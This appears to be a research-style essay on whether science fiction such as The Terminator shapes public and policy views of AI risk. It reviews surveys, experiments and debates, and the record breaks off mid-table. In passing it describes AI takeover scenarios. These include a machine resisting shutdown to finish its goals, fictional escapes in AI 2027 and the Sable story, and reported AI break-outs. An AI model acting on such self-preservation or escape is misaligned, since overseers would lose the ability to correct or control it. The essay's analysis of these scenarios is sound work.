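| Consciousness | Skynet becomes "self aware" just before the war | A machine could be dangerous without being conscious |
| Body | Skynet is a network, but humanoid machines do much of the killing | A system that only produces text could act through people |
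| Speed | Skynet becomes self-aware 25 days after it goes online | Researchers disagree about whether a takeover would be sudden or gradual |
| Goals | Skynet defends itself | The machine could have almost any goal, and would protect itself in order to achieve it |

According to skluug, Skynet's self-defence is a case of instrumental convergence, in which a machine resists being switched off because it couldn't then finish its task. This goes a little beyond what the characters say, since neither of their explanations mentions a task that Skynet still has to finish. HAL in *2001*, which has a mission to protect, is a clearer example. Still, the usual objection, that Skynet hates people, misdescribes the film.

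In the post, skluug concedes that a time-travelling assassin is silly, but nobody who asks whether AI risk is like *The Terminator* is thinking of the time travel. A more important difference is that people and machines fight on fairly equal terms in the film, because the plot requires people to have a chance. A superintelligence would be much harder to resist, so skluug concludes that the real danger is "worse than Terminator". The films also suggest that humanity could still win after the machines attack, but if the argument for existential risk is right, the precautions that matter are those taken before anyone builds the machine.

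Researchers who expect a different kind of catastrophe may have better grounds for rejecting the comparison with *The Terminator*. Dylan Matthews wrote in Vox that an AI disaster would be "creepier" than the film, and described two scenarios by Paul Christiano. In the bloodier one, AI systems seek influence, which Matthews took to mean persuading people. Christiano replied that he had meant control of resources in general, including the military, and that this scenario "really is more like Terminator". In a forum comment, someone who appears to be Matthews admitted that he hadn't seen the film for a while before writing the article.

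According to a post by skluug, people mostly reject the comparison between AI risk and *The Terminator* because they are afraid of sounding crazy. Skluug calls this dishonest and predicts that it will backfire when listeners are told that the danger is nothing like the film, and then that machines might exterminate humanity. The charge of dishonesty is unfair to anyone who sincerely thinks the film misleads people, and the prediction is untested.

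The search for dangerous asteroids is one encouraging precedent for using films. The philosopher Toby Ord has described how governments came to support the search after a comet hit Jupiter and two films, *Deep Impact* and *Armageddon*, dramatised an impact on Earth. But astronomers had watched the comet strike, so the films were not the only thing that made the danger vivid. Ord isn't optimistic about repeating this success with other risks.

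### "That's just science fiction"

Sceptics have called worries about AI "Terminator-like fantasies", a "Frankenstein complex" and the "nerd Apocalypse", among many other names collected in *AI Risk Skepticism* (Yampolskiy, 2021). Some sceptics are eminent in the field. In 2009 a panel of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence considered whether people might lose control of intelligent machines, and its summary reported scepticism about "the radical views expressed by futurists and science-fiction authors". That description leaves out the mathematician I. J. Good, who proposed the intelligence explosion, one of the ideas the panel reviewed.

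A longer survey by Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy (2023), also called *AI Risk Skepticism*, contains more examples. The roboticist Alan Winfield told readers of the *Guardian* in 2014 that AI would not turn into Frankenstein's monster. The entrepreneur Jeff Hawkins published an article in 2015 called *The Terminator Is Not Coming*.

Hawkins gave reasons for his view, though his title sounds like mere ridicule. He argued that intelligence doesn't by itself make a machine copy itself, and that a machine spreading through a computer network could do great harm but wouldn't kill everyone, because people could always turn the network off. Another sceptic wrote that the idea of an AI capturing the world by hacking was "strictly out of comic books". He argued that intelligence can only guess at patterns, so a machine would still have to do experiments in the physical world.

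Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy reply that a machine could copy itself to avoid being switched off and could use the internet to hire people for physical work. This disagreement is about what machines and networks can do, so whether Hawkins's argument is sound doesn't depend on the existence of Terminator films.

Both surveys are useful for finding such remarks, but they can't show how common they are. Both were written to refute the sceptics, and Yampolskiy compares some sceptics to people who deny climate change. He doesn't answer the dismissal directly either. In 2021 he listed "AI risk is science fiction" among objections he might analyse in future work.

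An idea can come from fiction and still be true. H. G. Wells wrote about "atomic bombs" in a 1914 novel, which Leo Szilard read before he thought of the nuclear chain reaction. Wells also wrote about a time machine and an invisible man. All three ideas appeared in his fiction, so knowing that doesn't help anyone tell which one physicists could build.

Dismissing AI risk as science fiction works against someone whose only reason for fearing AI is a film, but not against Bostrom or Häggström, whose arguments don't rely on films. Yampolskiy suspects that many AI researchers never consider such arguments, because sensational news coverage has given them a "Terminator-aversion" and they associate any mention of AI risk with Hollywood. This is plausible, but he offers no evidence of how many researchers react this way.

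### Generalizing from fictional evidence

A better objection to science fiction is that stories distort people's sense of what is likely. Yudkowsky, who believes AI is dangerous, calls this the "fallacy of generalization from fictional evidence." He first spoke of it in a 2003 talk, according to LessWrong's *Generalization From Fictional Evidence*. He explained it in *The Logical Fallacy of Generalization from Fictional Evidence* (2007).

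A forecaster can assign probabilities to three possible outcomes, but a novelist has to choose one. Yudkowsky illustrates this with a parody in which a hero entering an alien spacecraft carries a titanium sword with 30% probability, an iron crowbar with 20% and a black discus with 45%. Writers also choose outcomes that are fun to watch. Bostrom points out that films hardly ever show humanity suddenly dying out without warning, though this may be much more probable than heroes defeating an army of robots.

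Yudkowsky argues that people treat films as precedents. When someone mentions a very intelligent AI, they ask whether that led to nuclear war in *The Terminator*, as though the war had happened in another country. He doesn't claim that they think films predict the future, since nobody hid in a fallout shelter on 29 August 1997, the day Skynet becomes self-aware in the film.

Yudkowsky once caught himself arguing from fiction. In a discussion about connecting brains to computers, someone argued that this wouldn't make people much more intelligent, citing a character in a Vernor Vinge novel who had such a connection and didn't seem very powerful. Yudkowsky replied indignantly that the character had lost most of his hardware, then realised he was defending the abilities of someone fictional.

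Every detail added to a story makes it less probable, because one more thing has to happen, but can make it easier to believe. The conjunction fallacy is the mistake of judging two things together to be more likely than one of them alone. In 1982 Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked one group of professional forecasters for the probability that the United States and the Soviet Union would break off diplomatic relations the following year. They asked another group for the probability that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and the two countries would then break off relations. The second group's estimates were about three times as high, although an invasion of Poland was only one of many possible reasons for a break.

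People can easily make the same mistake about AI. Suppose there is a 10% chance of an AI catastrophe, a fifth of the possible catastrophes involve a military system, and a quarter of those begin with a nuclear attack. The chance of something like Skynet's war is then 0.10 × 0.20 × 0.25, or 0.5%. A person who has seen the film may find the nuclear attack easier to picture than "a catastrophe of some kind" and think it much more likely than 0.5%.

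A vivid story can also make people underestimate the danger. A sceptic might correctly judge Skynet's war to be very unlikely, at 0.5%, and conclude that AI catastrophe is very unlikely too. If the total risk is 10%, that conclusion ignores the other 9.5%, which comes from catastrophes that no famous film depicts.

Yudkowsky uses information theory to make a related point. He calls the idea that machines will put people in capsules, as in *The Matrix*, a "100-bit proposition", meaning one so specific that its odds start at about 1 to 2¹⁰⁰. Each bit of evidence doubles the odds, so 98 bits raise them to 1 to 4, and two more make them even. Nearly all the evidence is therefore needed just to make the possibility worth discussing. Someone who starts by asking whether *The Matrix* will come true is discussing it without that evidence. The figure of 100 is only an illustration, since the actual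 number can't be measured.

Films also limit the questions people ask. Journalists used to ask Yudkowsky whether the future would be like *2001* or like *A.I.*, Steven Spielberg's film about a robot boy. He compares this to asking whether a government should cut benefits for disabled veterans or raise taxes on the rich, as if those were the only choices.

This is compatible with the forum post in defence of *The Terminator*, because a film can closely resemble a real danger without being evidence that the danger exists. So it may be reasonable to use Skynet to explain what people are worried about, but not to persuade anyone that they are right to worry.

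### Killer robots at the United Nations

Campaigners against autonomous weapons could hardly avoid comparisons with science fiction, because they want to ban machines that choose and kill people without a human decision. For *Rethinking the Political / -Science- / Fiction Nexus* (2016), the political scientist Charli Carpenter interviewed leading campaigners and took part in campaign events as an observer to study how they dealt with these comparisons.

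In *The SkyNet factor* (Good Authority, 2014), Carpenter argues that most of the science fiction in the debate over autonomous weapons came from journalists and opponents of the campaign against them. Delegates from 87 countries discussed the weapons in Geneva in May 2014. The *Wall Street Journal* ran a headline about "Judgment Day" with a still from *RoboCop*, and Reuters used a picture from *The Terminator*. No campaigner mentioned either film in a speech at the meeting. But Nils Melzer, an expert from a security policy centre in Geneva, began his slides with an image from *Terminator 2* and promised an "objective" view that wouldn't demonise the weapons. Ronald Arkin, a professor who supports them, accused the campaign of "hype".

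Fear of ridicule had already delayed the campaign. When a network of worried scientists and philosophers asked disarmament groups for help, the groups refused because they thought people would dismiss the issue as science fiction. They did not launch the campaign until April 2013, six years after scientists first raised the alarm.

By then the press was using film references anyway, and the groups called themselves the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots. Marc Garlasco, a veteran of earlier disarmament campaigns, compared this to the way a character in *Game of Thrones* turns insults into armour. He thought it was effective to mention science fiction, get it out of the way and then talk about the real world. The campaigners said "killer robots" to the public but "fully autonomous weapons" to governments and military lawyers. Their mascot was a friendly robot called David Wreckham.

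Carpenter writes that apart from its name, the campaign generally avoided science-fiction metaphors. This seems to understate its use of science fiction a little. According to *Killer Robots in the Cross-hairs of New NGO Campaign* (Fortune, 2013), the launch outside Britain's Parliament featured a life-size talking robot and had "all the trappings of a sci-fi film". Mary Wareham, the campaign's coordinator, said that the campaign wasn't talking about the Terminator, but in 2014 she published articles called *Robocop Hits the Right Messages* and *Science Fiction May Become Reality with Killer Robots*. The campaigners apparently followed Garlasco's recommendation to use science fiction to get attention but not to make their case.

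Their case didn't depend on it. The laws of war require soldiers to distinguish fighters from civilians, and the roboticist Noel Sharkey said he could see no way for autonomous robots to do this. A delegate could assess that claim without considering science fiction. A survey by Carpenter also suggests that the name affected press coverage more than public support.

In *Friday Nerd Blegging*, Carpenter suggests that the silliness of science-fiction metaphors can also ease tension between opponents in a debate. Diplomats and activists who disagree about weapons may still have enjoyed the same television series, and joking about it reminds them that they have something in common.

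### Generals and presidents

*How science-fiction tropes shape military AI*, an article in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, reports that American defence officials also draw on popular culture to explain the stakes of AI and how the armed forces might use it. The article warns that picturing future war as a world of Terminators may hide more mundane uses, such as processing data and helping commanders make decisions. For example, a program that ranks possible targets could contribute to many deaths even if a person still gives every order to fire.

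Timnit Gebru, who is best known for work on AI's present harms, told the magazine that popular culture has "this huge power to shape peoples' thinking". So people worried about extinction aren't the only ones who take the films seriously. But her remark is about popular culture in general and isn't evidence that a film has changed any particular military decision.

In the most famous case of a film reaching a politician, the film's influence is also unclear. When President Joe Biden signed an executive order on AI in October 2023, the Associated Press reported that he had watched *Mission: Impossible – Dead Reckoning*, the film about the Entity, at the presidential retreat at Camp David. Bruce Reed, his deputy chief of staff, said that if the president hadn't already been worried about AI, the film gave him plenty more to worry about.

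Reed's remark doesn't support the story many people repeated, that Biden regulated AI because of a Tom Cruise film. Biden had also seen AI-generated pictures of himself and heard cloned voices, and his officials had been working on AI policy for months. The film may have made the danger more vivid to him, but we can't tell whether the order would have been different without it.

### Scenarios written to persuade

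Some people write fiction to persuade the public to take AI risk seriously. *AI 2027*, which the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo published with Scott Alexander and three others in April 2025, follows a fictional company called OpenBrain as its AI systems take over more and more of its research. The story has two endings. In one, the United States keeps racing against China and the AI eventually kills nearly everyone. In the other, the company slows down and people keep control of the AI.

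*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* includes a story in which a company called Galvanic trains an AI called Sable, which escapes the company's control and brings about the end of humanity. Yudkowsky and Soares present the story as one way human extinction could happen, not as a prediction. They think people can know who will win without knowing how, just as a beginner can be sure of losing to a chess champion without predicting the moves.

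A scenario can be more specific than an abstract argument. A philosopher can write that a machine "gains control", but a storyteller has to decide who gives it access to which computers, what its makers notice and why they don't stop it. If the storyteller can't find believable answers, the argument may have a gap. Critics can also dispute a particular step, for example by arguing that the company's security staff would have noticed the machine's escape. If the story includes dates, readers can compare its early chapters with real events.

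But these stories have the weakness that Yudkowsky described in 2007, when he wrote that an author can't say "I don't know" about what happens next. *AI 2027* takes its title from the single most likely year in the forecasts behind it, though the median dates were somewhat later. Suppose a forecaster gives 2027 a 20% chance and no other year more than 15%. That makes 2027 the most likely year, but it still has an 80% chance of being wrong. A story set in 2027 leaves out that 80%. A note explaining this may not help much, because readers tend to remember the plot better than the note.

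Michael Shermer, founder of the Skeptics Society, makes a more general objection, which Yampolskiy quotes. He says doomsday scenarios involve "a long sequence of if-then contingencies" and that the catastrophe doesn't happen if any of them fails. If a scenario has six steps and each has a 70% chance of following from the one before, the chance of the whole scenario is 0.7⁶, or about 12%.

Shermer's objection is a good reason to doubt any particular story, but a weaker reason to doubt that there will be a catastrophe. Yampolskiy argues that a dangerous AI could come about in countless ways, including through mistakes in its design or training, or because someone builds it on purpose. If there were ten independent routes to catastrophe with a 2% chance each, the chance of at least one would be 1 − 0.98¹⁰, or about 18%. But the routes aren't really independent. Most of them depend on someone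 being able to build a sufficiently powerful machine, and if nobody can, those routes all fail. The objection is therefore strongest against the steps that the scenarios share.

The Future of Life Institute, which had tired of Terminator imagery, now supports hopeful fiction. It has run a competition for teams to imagine worlds with friendly AI and helped sponsor a contest for television scripts. In the winning script, AI serves everyone in a town equally until a rare murder disturbs the peace. Javorsky argues that people can't steer towards a good future if they have never imagined one.

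Pat Pataranutaporn of the MIT Media Lab, who also wants more hopeful stories, helped study how expectations affect conversations with chatbots. According to Scientific American, people who expected a chatbot to be manipulative could start a hostile exchange in which it behaved as they expected. This finding is about how people use chatbots, and doesn't show that stories give AI systems dangerous goals. Hopeful fiction may well help people decide what they want from AI, but neither a story about a town where AI treats everyone fairly nor *The Terminator* is evidence of what will happen.

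## Does science fiction change what people believe about AI?

Researchers have found little sign that science fiction has made the general public more afraid of AI. Most people know the Terminator, but few mention it when asked what AI is. In an American survey, people who watched a lot of science fiction were no more opposed to AI than anyone else, and in an experiment, pictures of the Terminator made no difference by themselves. The clearest exception is a small group of keen fans, who opposed autonomous weapons more than other people did, especially after being reminded of the films they had seen. But most of this research predates ChatGPT, and it can't rule out a slow influence over many years.

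### What comes to mind

The simplest method is to ask people about AI and see whether they bring up a film. Cave and colleagues surveyed 1,078 people online and weighted the answers to match the UK population. Of those surveyed, 622 answered the question "How would you describe Artificial Intelligence to a friend?" Among them, 42% gave a plausible description, such as a computer that learns or makes decisions, and 25% mentioned robots. Only 14 people, about 2%, mentioned fiction. Six named the film *A.I.*, and two named *The Terminator*.

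A film can influence people who don't mention it. Cave and colleagues think so many people answered "robots" partly because AI is shown with a robot body on screen, but they also point out that robotics and AI overlap as fields. Another 36 people wrote little more than "scary" or "creepy", which doesn't show where the feeling came from.

The survey also asked about the four hopes and four fears that Cave and Dihal had found in stories about AI. These were the results for the fears:

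| Fear | Had heard of it | Concerned | Thought it likely |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obsolescence: machines replace people | 55% | 51% | 35% |
| Alienation: people prefer machines to one another | 20% | 51% | 18% |
| Uprising: computers become more powerful than people | 44% | 45% | 30% |
| Inhumanity: people become more machine than human | 13% | 38% | 12% |

Alienation worried people as much as obsolescence did, although far fewer had heard of it. People may therefore not need a familiar story to find an idea unpleasant. The table is a poor guide to the influence of films because the survey asked whether people had heard of each idea "in the media or in conversation". Someone who had read Stephen Hawking's warning would give the same answer as someone who had seen *The Matrix*.

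Americans mentioned fiction more often. In March 2020, Brewer, Bingaman and colleagues (2022), in *Media Use, Interpersonal Communication, and Attitudes Toward Artificial Intelligence*, asked 1,936 adults for the first thing that came to mind about AI. About 11% mentioned science fiction, including 35 people (just under 2%) who named the Terminator or Skynet. A few thought of friendly machines, such as Data in *Star Trek*. The wording of the question probably explains some of the difference from Britain, where people were asked for a description, which invites a definition rather than the name of a film.

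In the same answers, 13% of people mentioned some danger or fear, such as job losses, surveillance or the end of the world. Only about 1% mentioned both a danger and science fiction, so most people who raised a danger did not refer to science fiction.

### Do people believe what they see on screen?

Nader, Toprac and colleagues (2022) asked about films directly in *Public understanding of artificial intelligence through entertainment media*. They began with focus groups of film students, computer science students and staff at the University of Texas at Austin, who watched clips from films such as *Terminator 2* and *2001*. Only one participant thought a catastrophe like the one in *The Terminator* was realistic. This person imagined something closer to Bostrom's calculating machine than to Skynet, a machine brilliant in one way and stupid in another that would ruin the world by accident while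 trying to "optimize some product".

The researchers then surveyed 1,222 Americans in the spring of 2020. Killer robots were among the most familiar images of AI in entertainment; 527 people chose them from a list. But only 228 (19%) thought AI could take over the world. Far more thought it could replace human jobs (624) or run surveillance on people (532).

About as many people got information about AI from entertainment (560) as from the news (572), and many used both. Those who relied on entertainment were no more likely than others to think AI could take over the world.

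Nader and colleagues did report that people who thought entertainment depicted AI realistically had 1.3 times the odds of believing in a takeover. The printed p-value is 0.005, which means that chance would produce a gap at least this large about once in 200 surveys if there were no real difference. But that p-value doesn't match the counts they give. Among the 455 people who found the portrayals realistic, 108 believed in a takeover (24%), compared with 33 of the 175 who found them unrealistic (19%). A standard chi-square test on these counts gives a p-value of about 0.19, so the gap could easily be due to chance.

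Even a solid link would be hard to interpret, because a person who already expects machines to take over has a reason to call *The Terminator* realistic. Among people who took a side, 83% of those who found the portrayals realistic were optimistic about the future of AI, compared with 64% of those who found them unrealistic. Those who found them realistic were also less likely to think that AI could replace human jobs. Some of them may have had friendly robots such as R2-D2 in mind.

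### The Terminator's fame and its influence

Some writers treat the Terminator's fame as proof of its influence. They cite a 2019 German survey of 1,283 people in which 76% named the Terminator. The Allensbach Institute conducted the survey for the German Informatics Society, whose announcement called the Terminator and R2-D2 the best-known AIs in Germany. But the thesis chapter *AI and science fiction* presents the figure as confirmation that the films have had a lasting impact on how the public sees AI. Yokogawa's *Artificial Intelligence*, a company blog post, cites the same survey and assumes that such stories shape expectations.

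Neither tested the claim, and the survey couldn't have, because the question was only about fictional machines. The survey also found that 65% knew R2-D2 and 59% knew K.I.T.T., the talking car from *Knight Rider*. If fame were enough to shape opinion, these two loyal, helpful machines should have done a lot to reassure people.

Most Germans who know the Terminator don't seem to expect anything like its war. In Bitkom's *Künstliche Intelligenz* (2020), a poll of 1,004 people by a German technology association, 76% knew the Terminator and 20% believed that machines would one day take over the world. Even if everyone who believed this knew the Terminator, almost three-quarters of those who knew it didn't share the belief. The film may still have had an effect, because without it the 20% figure might have been lower, say 15%.

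The Gesellschaft für Informatik's *Umfrage* (2019) also found that Germans would think of AI as male if it had a gender, although most digital assistants have a female voice by default. People may therefore get their picture of AI from something other than these assistants, such as Arnold Schwarzenegger's films or the men who run technology companies, but the survey can't distinguish between these explanations.

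Claims about science fiction's effect on politics also often go untested. HIIG's *Terminator wird uns nicht retten* (2018), a post from a Berlin research institute, argues that science fiction distracts from the legal and ethical problems AI already causes. Establishing this would require a comparison, for example between the concerns of people who had just seen a science-fiction film and those of people who hadn't. In *Rethinking the Political / -Science- / Fiction Nexus*, Carpenter noted that scholars of international relations often assert a link between popular culture and policy but rarely test it with data.

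When New York City's police acquired robotic dogs in 2020, many residents thought of "Metalhead", an episode of *Black Mirror* in which similar machines hunt people. Nader and colleagues report that City Council members mentioned the resemblance when they denounced the decision, and the contract ended in April 2021. The episode gave opponents a vivid comparison, but the case doesn't show that it changed the outcome, because people who dislike police surveillance might have fought the robots anyway.

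### Large collections of text

Newspapers and social media contain far more text than any survey and cover decades. In 2017 Ethan Fast and Eric Horvitz published an analysis of thirty years of AI coverage in the New York Times. Nader and colleagues report that it associated AI with space weapons in 1986, science fiction in the 1990s, chess in 1996, search engines in 2006 and driverless vehicles in 2016. These associations show the order of topics but not the share of articles that mentioned fiction.

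*Method, Mind, and Morality* (Anthis, Brynjolfsson and Evans, 2026) points out that the same analysis found growing concern about losing control of AI. If science fiction became a less typical subject while that concern grew, the concern probably didn't depend on how often the newspaper wrote about it. But the evidence is indirect and comes from one newspaper.

Anthis and colleagues themselves analysed millions of newspaper articles and social media posts, and interviewed 57 AI professionals, 30 of them in 2021 and 27 in 2023. They identified three main debates:

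- how people should build AI, by writing rules or by training ever larger systems
- whether an AI system is a passive tool or something like a mind
- whether to speed up or slow down its development

None of the three is directly about fiction, although a film might affect someone's position on any of them. A person who thinks of a chatbot as a mind may have got the idea from *Her* or from a long conversation with a chatbot.

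A collection of texts can't separate these explanations, because it records what journalists and users wrote but not what they had watched or whether their readers agreed. Anthis and colleagues designed their study to develop a theory of how people make sense of AI, not to test what causes people's beliefs about it.

### Do films frighten people, or do frightened people choose the films?

Suppose that 200 people out of 1,000 expect machines to take over the world. Half of those 200 like films about hostile machines and watch them, as do a quarter of the other 800. The audience is then 100 + 200 = 300 people, of whom 100, or 33%, expect a takeover. Of the 700 people who don't watch the films, 100, or 14%, expect one. In a survey, viewers would be more than twice as likely as non-viewers to expect a takeover, even though the films hadn't changed anyone's mind.

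Selection can also hide an effect. People who love technology may watch more science fiction and start out with a higher opinion of AI. If the films made them somewhat more fearful, they might end up with the same opinion as everyone else, and a survey would find no difference.

Following the same people over time can reduce this problem. Brewer and colleagues interviewed 1,205 of their respondents again in the autumn of 2020, about six months after the first interview. They tested whether people who had reported watching more science fiction changed their attitudes differently from people who started with similar attitudes but watched less. Overall, science-fiction viewing did not predict a change in support for AI, nor had it predicted support at the start.

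Support, measured on a scale from 0 to 4, varied within the sample. Among people who followed technology news closely, the researchers' model predicted a score of 2.89 for regular science-fiction viewers and 2.30 for people who seldom watched any. Among science-fiction fans, it predicted 1.77 for those who often talked about technology with family, friends or colleagues, and 2.65 for those who rarely did.

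Brewer and colleagues suggest that mostly positive news made the friendly machines in films seem more believable, while conversations tended to be about the menacing ones, which are more fun to discuss. They didn't record what people talked about, so this is a guess. These combinations also matter little for the public as a whole. Adding them to the model, along with one between talking and following the news, raised the share of variation it explained from 48.5% to 49.3%.

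The follow-up can detect changes in opinion over six months, but not the effect of earlier viewing. Someone who had watched science fiction for thirty years would already have formed an opinion by March 2020, and the comparison uses that opinion as its starting point.

Watching science fiction can also go with both hope and worry about AI. *Artists or art thieves?* (Brewer, Cuddy and colleagues, 2025) reports a survey of 1,035 Americans in which science-fiction viewing predicted both support for AI art and the belief that image generators would take jobs. Asking only whether films make people "for" or "against" AI would miss this combination.

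### Reminding people of killer robots

Kevin Young and Charli Carpenter studied opinion on autonomous weapons with an experiment, randomly assigning people to treatments so that they couldn't choose their own group. They described the results in Good Authority in 2018, responding to a New York Times article in which Ed Finn argued that stories about rogue machines influence decisions about real ones. Young and Carpenter thought nobody had properly tested this claim.

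Researchers showed a representative sample of 1,000 Americans a list of popular films and series, including several about killer robots, and asked which they had seen. Half the sample answered this question before giving their views on autonomous weapons, and half afterwards. Psychologists call the early reminder priming. If thinking about the Terminator makes people more hostile to such weapons, the group asked about films first should be more opposed. The researchers also tested whether calling the weapons "killer robots" in a question affected the answers.

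Neither the reminder nor the name made a significant difference in the sample as a whole. But people who had seen a lot of science fiction were more opposed to autonomous weapons, and the reminder strengthened opposition only among the most devoted fans.

Young and Carpenter chose at random who got the reminder, so its effect on fans is better evidence of a cause than the fans' greater opposition, which could have existed before they saw the films. But researchers who look at enough subgroups will eventually find an effect by chance, so another experiment is needed to confirm the reminder's effect.

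A survey of the public can miss an effect on fans. If fans make up 10% of the population and a reminder raises their opposition by 20 percentage points, opposition in the whole population rises by only two points. With 500 people in each half of the sample, the margin of error for the difference can be about six points, so the survey would probably not detect the change.

Young and Carpenter also asked people to explain their views. Few mentioned science fiction, and most gave moral, philosophical or tactical reasons for not letting a machine decide whom to kill. Young and Carpenter conclude that Americans are afraid of the weapons themselves, which fits Carpenter's earlier finding that the words "killer robots" did not increase support for a ban. People aren't always aware of what has influenced them, though, so their explanations are weaker evidence than the randomly assigned reminder.

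### Pictures of Skynet

Bingaman, Brewer and colleagues (2021), in *Siri, Show Me Scary Images of AI*, tested pictures instead of memories. Their experiment was part of the March 2020 survey of 1,936 Americans. Everyone read a short definition of AI, and the researchers then varied two things at random:

- The text was a sentence on how AI could improve lives, a sentence warning that it "could spell the end of humanity", both sentences, or neither.
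- The pictures showed digital assistants (Alexa and Siri), two real robots, or film villains (the Skynet logo, a Terminator and the robot Ultron from the *Avengers* films). One group saw no pictures.

People then rated their support for developing AI, funding research on it and banning it, and the researchers combined these ratings into a score from 0 to 4. The pictures had no significant effect by themselves, but the text had a small one. People who read only the hopeful sentence averaged 2.59, and those who read only the warning averaged 2.41.

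The pictures did matter in combination with the text. Support was highest, at 2.70, among people who saw Alexa and Siri with the hopeful sentence, and lowest, at 2.22, among those who saw Skynet and Ultron with the warning. These groups saw different text as well as different pictures, so the gap of about half a point can't be attributed to the film pictures alone. They were also the most extreme of 16 groups of about 120 people each, and such extremes tend to exaggerate the real difference. The combination of text and picture explained only about 1% of the variation in support.

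Bingaman and colleagues suggest that a picture without a message was too ambiguous to affect opinion. That seems plausible, since a Terminator next to a neutral definition might look like a joke. If they are right, a picture of a robot may matter more in a newspaper article that is already alarming. But the participants only saw a few still pictures and gave their opinions immediately. A two-hour film or a hundred alarming articles could have a much larger effect.

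Experiments on other kinds of fiction show that stories can change political attitudes. *It's the End of the World and They Know It* (2018) reports three experiments on dystopian stories in general. The stories made people more willing to justify radical political action, including violence. Contrary to what many had assumed, they did not reduce people's trust in politics or their sense that they could influence it. Science fiction could therefore change opinions about AI, but perhaps not in the way that critics of *The Terminator* expect.

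### Films in the age of chatbots

The main surveys and experiments described here predate the end of 2022, when most people had little direct experience of anything they would call AI. Stories should have the most influence when people have no other source of information. People now interact with AI directly, as NatCen (2025) notes. Someone who uses a chatbot every day can compare HAL with a program that helps with her emails and sometimes makes up facts.

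Direct experience with AI hasn't necessarily made people calmer about it. The third wave of the UK government's *Public attitudes to data and AI* found that a third of the public used chatbots at least once a month. People said they understood AI better than before, but a growing share expected it to harm society overall, and "scary" was still a common word they used to describe it. Using a chatbot may replace a fear of robots with a fear of losing a job, or people may be reacting to the news. The survey can't separate these two explanations.

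Someone who says that an AI system might escape human control may be thinking of Skynet or of the break-outs that AI companies reported in the summer of 2026. Counting every such survey answer as a sign of science fiction's influence would exaggerate that influence.

### An experiment that could settle more of it

A better test would use a new film, because so many people have already seen *The Terminator*. Researchers could randomly assign volunteers to watch the new film about a hostile AI, an equally tense thriller without AI, or a film about a friendly AI. They would need the thriller for comparison because any frightening film might briefly make people more anxious. They would ask about AI before the film, just after it and again a few months later, mixing these questions with others to hide the study's purpose.

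The questions should be specific. Answers to "Do you support AI?" would mix hopes for medicine with fears of unemployment. It would be more useful to ask how likely people think AI is to escape human control, and whether they would support a particular law. The researchers should also record how often people use chatbots, to see whether films have less effect on regular users.

The groups would have to be large. Suppose 20% of people who watch the thriller expect machines to take over, compared with 25% of those who watch the AI film. The researchers would need about 1,100 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5% significance level.

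Watching a film for a study differs from choosing one at the cinema. To get closer to ordinary viewing, researchers could give free tickets to a random half of a sample and compare everyone who received a ticket with everyone who didn't, whether or not they went. If the tickets raised attendance by 40 percentage points and the share expecting an AI takeover by two points, the effect on people who went because of the ticket would be 2 / 0.4, or five percentage points. The calculation assumes that the tickets changed opinions only by getting people to see the film. This design would be much more expensive, because detecting a two-point difference takes about 6,500 people in each group.

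Both designs measure the effect of one more film on people who have already seen many. Even if that film changed nothing, earlier ones might already have shaped their opinions. To measure that earlier influence, researchers would need a comparable group of people who grew up without such stories, which would be hard to find.

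## What do warnings of extinction do to the public and to policy?

Critics complain that talk of extinction distracts people from the harm AI is already doing. Experiments with more than 10,000 people found little evidence that it distracts individual readers. Headlines about catastrophe made people somewhat more worried about catastrophe, but they stayed worried about present harms. Talk of extinction could still distract governments and newsrooms, though there is less evidence about them. Some campaigners who fear extinction now doubt that talking about it wins public support.

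### The distraction charge

In June 2023, soon after hundreds of experts had called reducing the risk of extinction from AI a global priority, the editors of *Nature* told people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday". They wrote that "fearmongering narratives about existential risks are not constructive", as the philosopher Huw Price recounts in *Big bang, low bar* (2024). Alex Hanna and Emily Bender made a similar case in *Scientific American*, also in 2023, contrasting the real harm AI causes with "end-of-humanity hype".

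The argument that extinction warnings distract from present harms depends on attention being scarce. A newspaper has one front page and a minister has a limited number of meetings, so discussion of a future superintelligence leaves less time for a program that rejects women's job applications. Critics add that this suits the companies, because discussing a machine that doesn't exist costs them very little, whereas they might have to withdraw a biased product they already sell or pay for the harm it causes.

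The worry is older than ChatGPT. One scholar interviewed for *Expert views about missing AI narratives* said that the vivid stories of Nick Bostrom and Max Tegmark make superintelligence "a very easy thing to talk about", though that doesn't make it the greatest risk.

People who call extinction warnings a distraction sometimes disagree about what they distract from. *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* reports that Britain's House of Lords called apocalyptic concerns exaggerated and said they must not distract policymakers. The Lords listed cyberattacks, child abuse material, terrorist content and disinformation as near-term dangers, though they could not rule out catastrophe. The same article includes a more radical charge, that rich countries are "minimizing future suffering while remaining ignorant of actual suffering" in poorer ones. It mentions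 the disinformation that Kenya suffered before large language models existed.

Swoboda and colleagues, who broke the charge into separate causal claims, also doubt that companies use warnings of extinction to change the subject. They point out that companies have recently expressed a lot of concern in public about immediate harms, which can damage a brand. OpenAI had also asked departing employees to sign agreements not to criticise it. These agreements restrict talk about every kind of harm, including extinction, so they look more like an attempt to avoid criticism altogether.

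### Three experiments with headlines

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested the charge of distraction on ordinary readers in three online experiments between February and June 2024. The first had 3,000 American participants, the second had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third had 4,800 Americans. Hoes and Gilardi registered their hypotheses in advance, which makes it harder to search the data afterwards for a result they like.

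Hoes and Gilardi randomly assigned participants to four groups. Three groups each read five headlines with their opening lines. One group read about AI as a threat to humanity's existence, another about present harms such as bias and misinformation, and the third about AI's benefits. The fourth group read nothing. Hoes and Gilardi used ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that the three sets would differ only in subject.

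Participants then rated existential risks, present harms and benefits. In the first experiment, they rated how likely AI was to cause each outcome or be capable of causing it. Hoes and Gilardi realised that this question might mix up how probable an outcome is with how bad it would be, so in the second experiment they asked separately how likely each outcome was within ten years and how significant it would be. They asked all three questions in the third experiment.

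The headlines about extinction raised concern about extinction. On a scale from 1 to 5, ratings of AI's capability to cause it rose by 0.28 points in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. On a scale from 1 to 10, the rise was 0.31 points and could have been due to chance.

The table below shows how the same headlines affected people's ratings of present harms. Hoes and Gilardi registered 69 hypotheses, and with that many tests, about three would look significant at the 5% level even if the headlines had no effect. The adjusted p-values correct for this.

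| Rating of present harms | Experiment | Change in points | Adjusted p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
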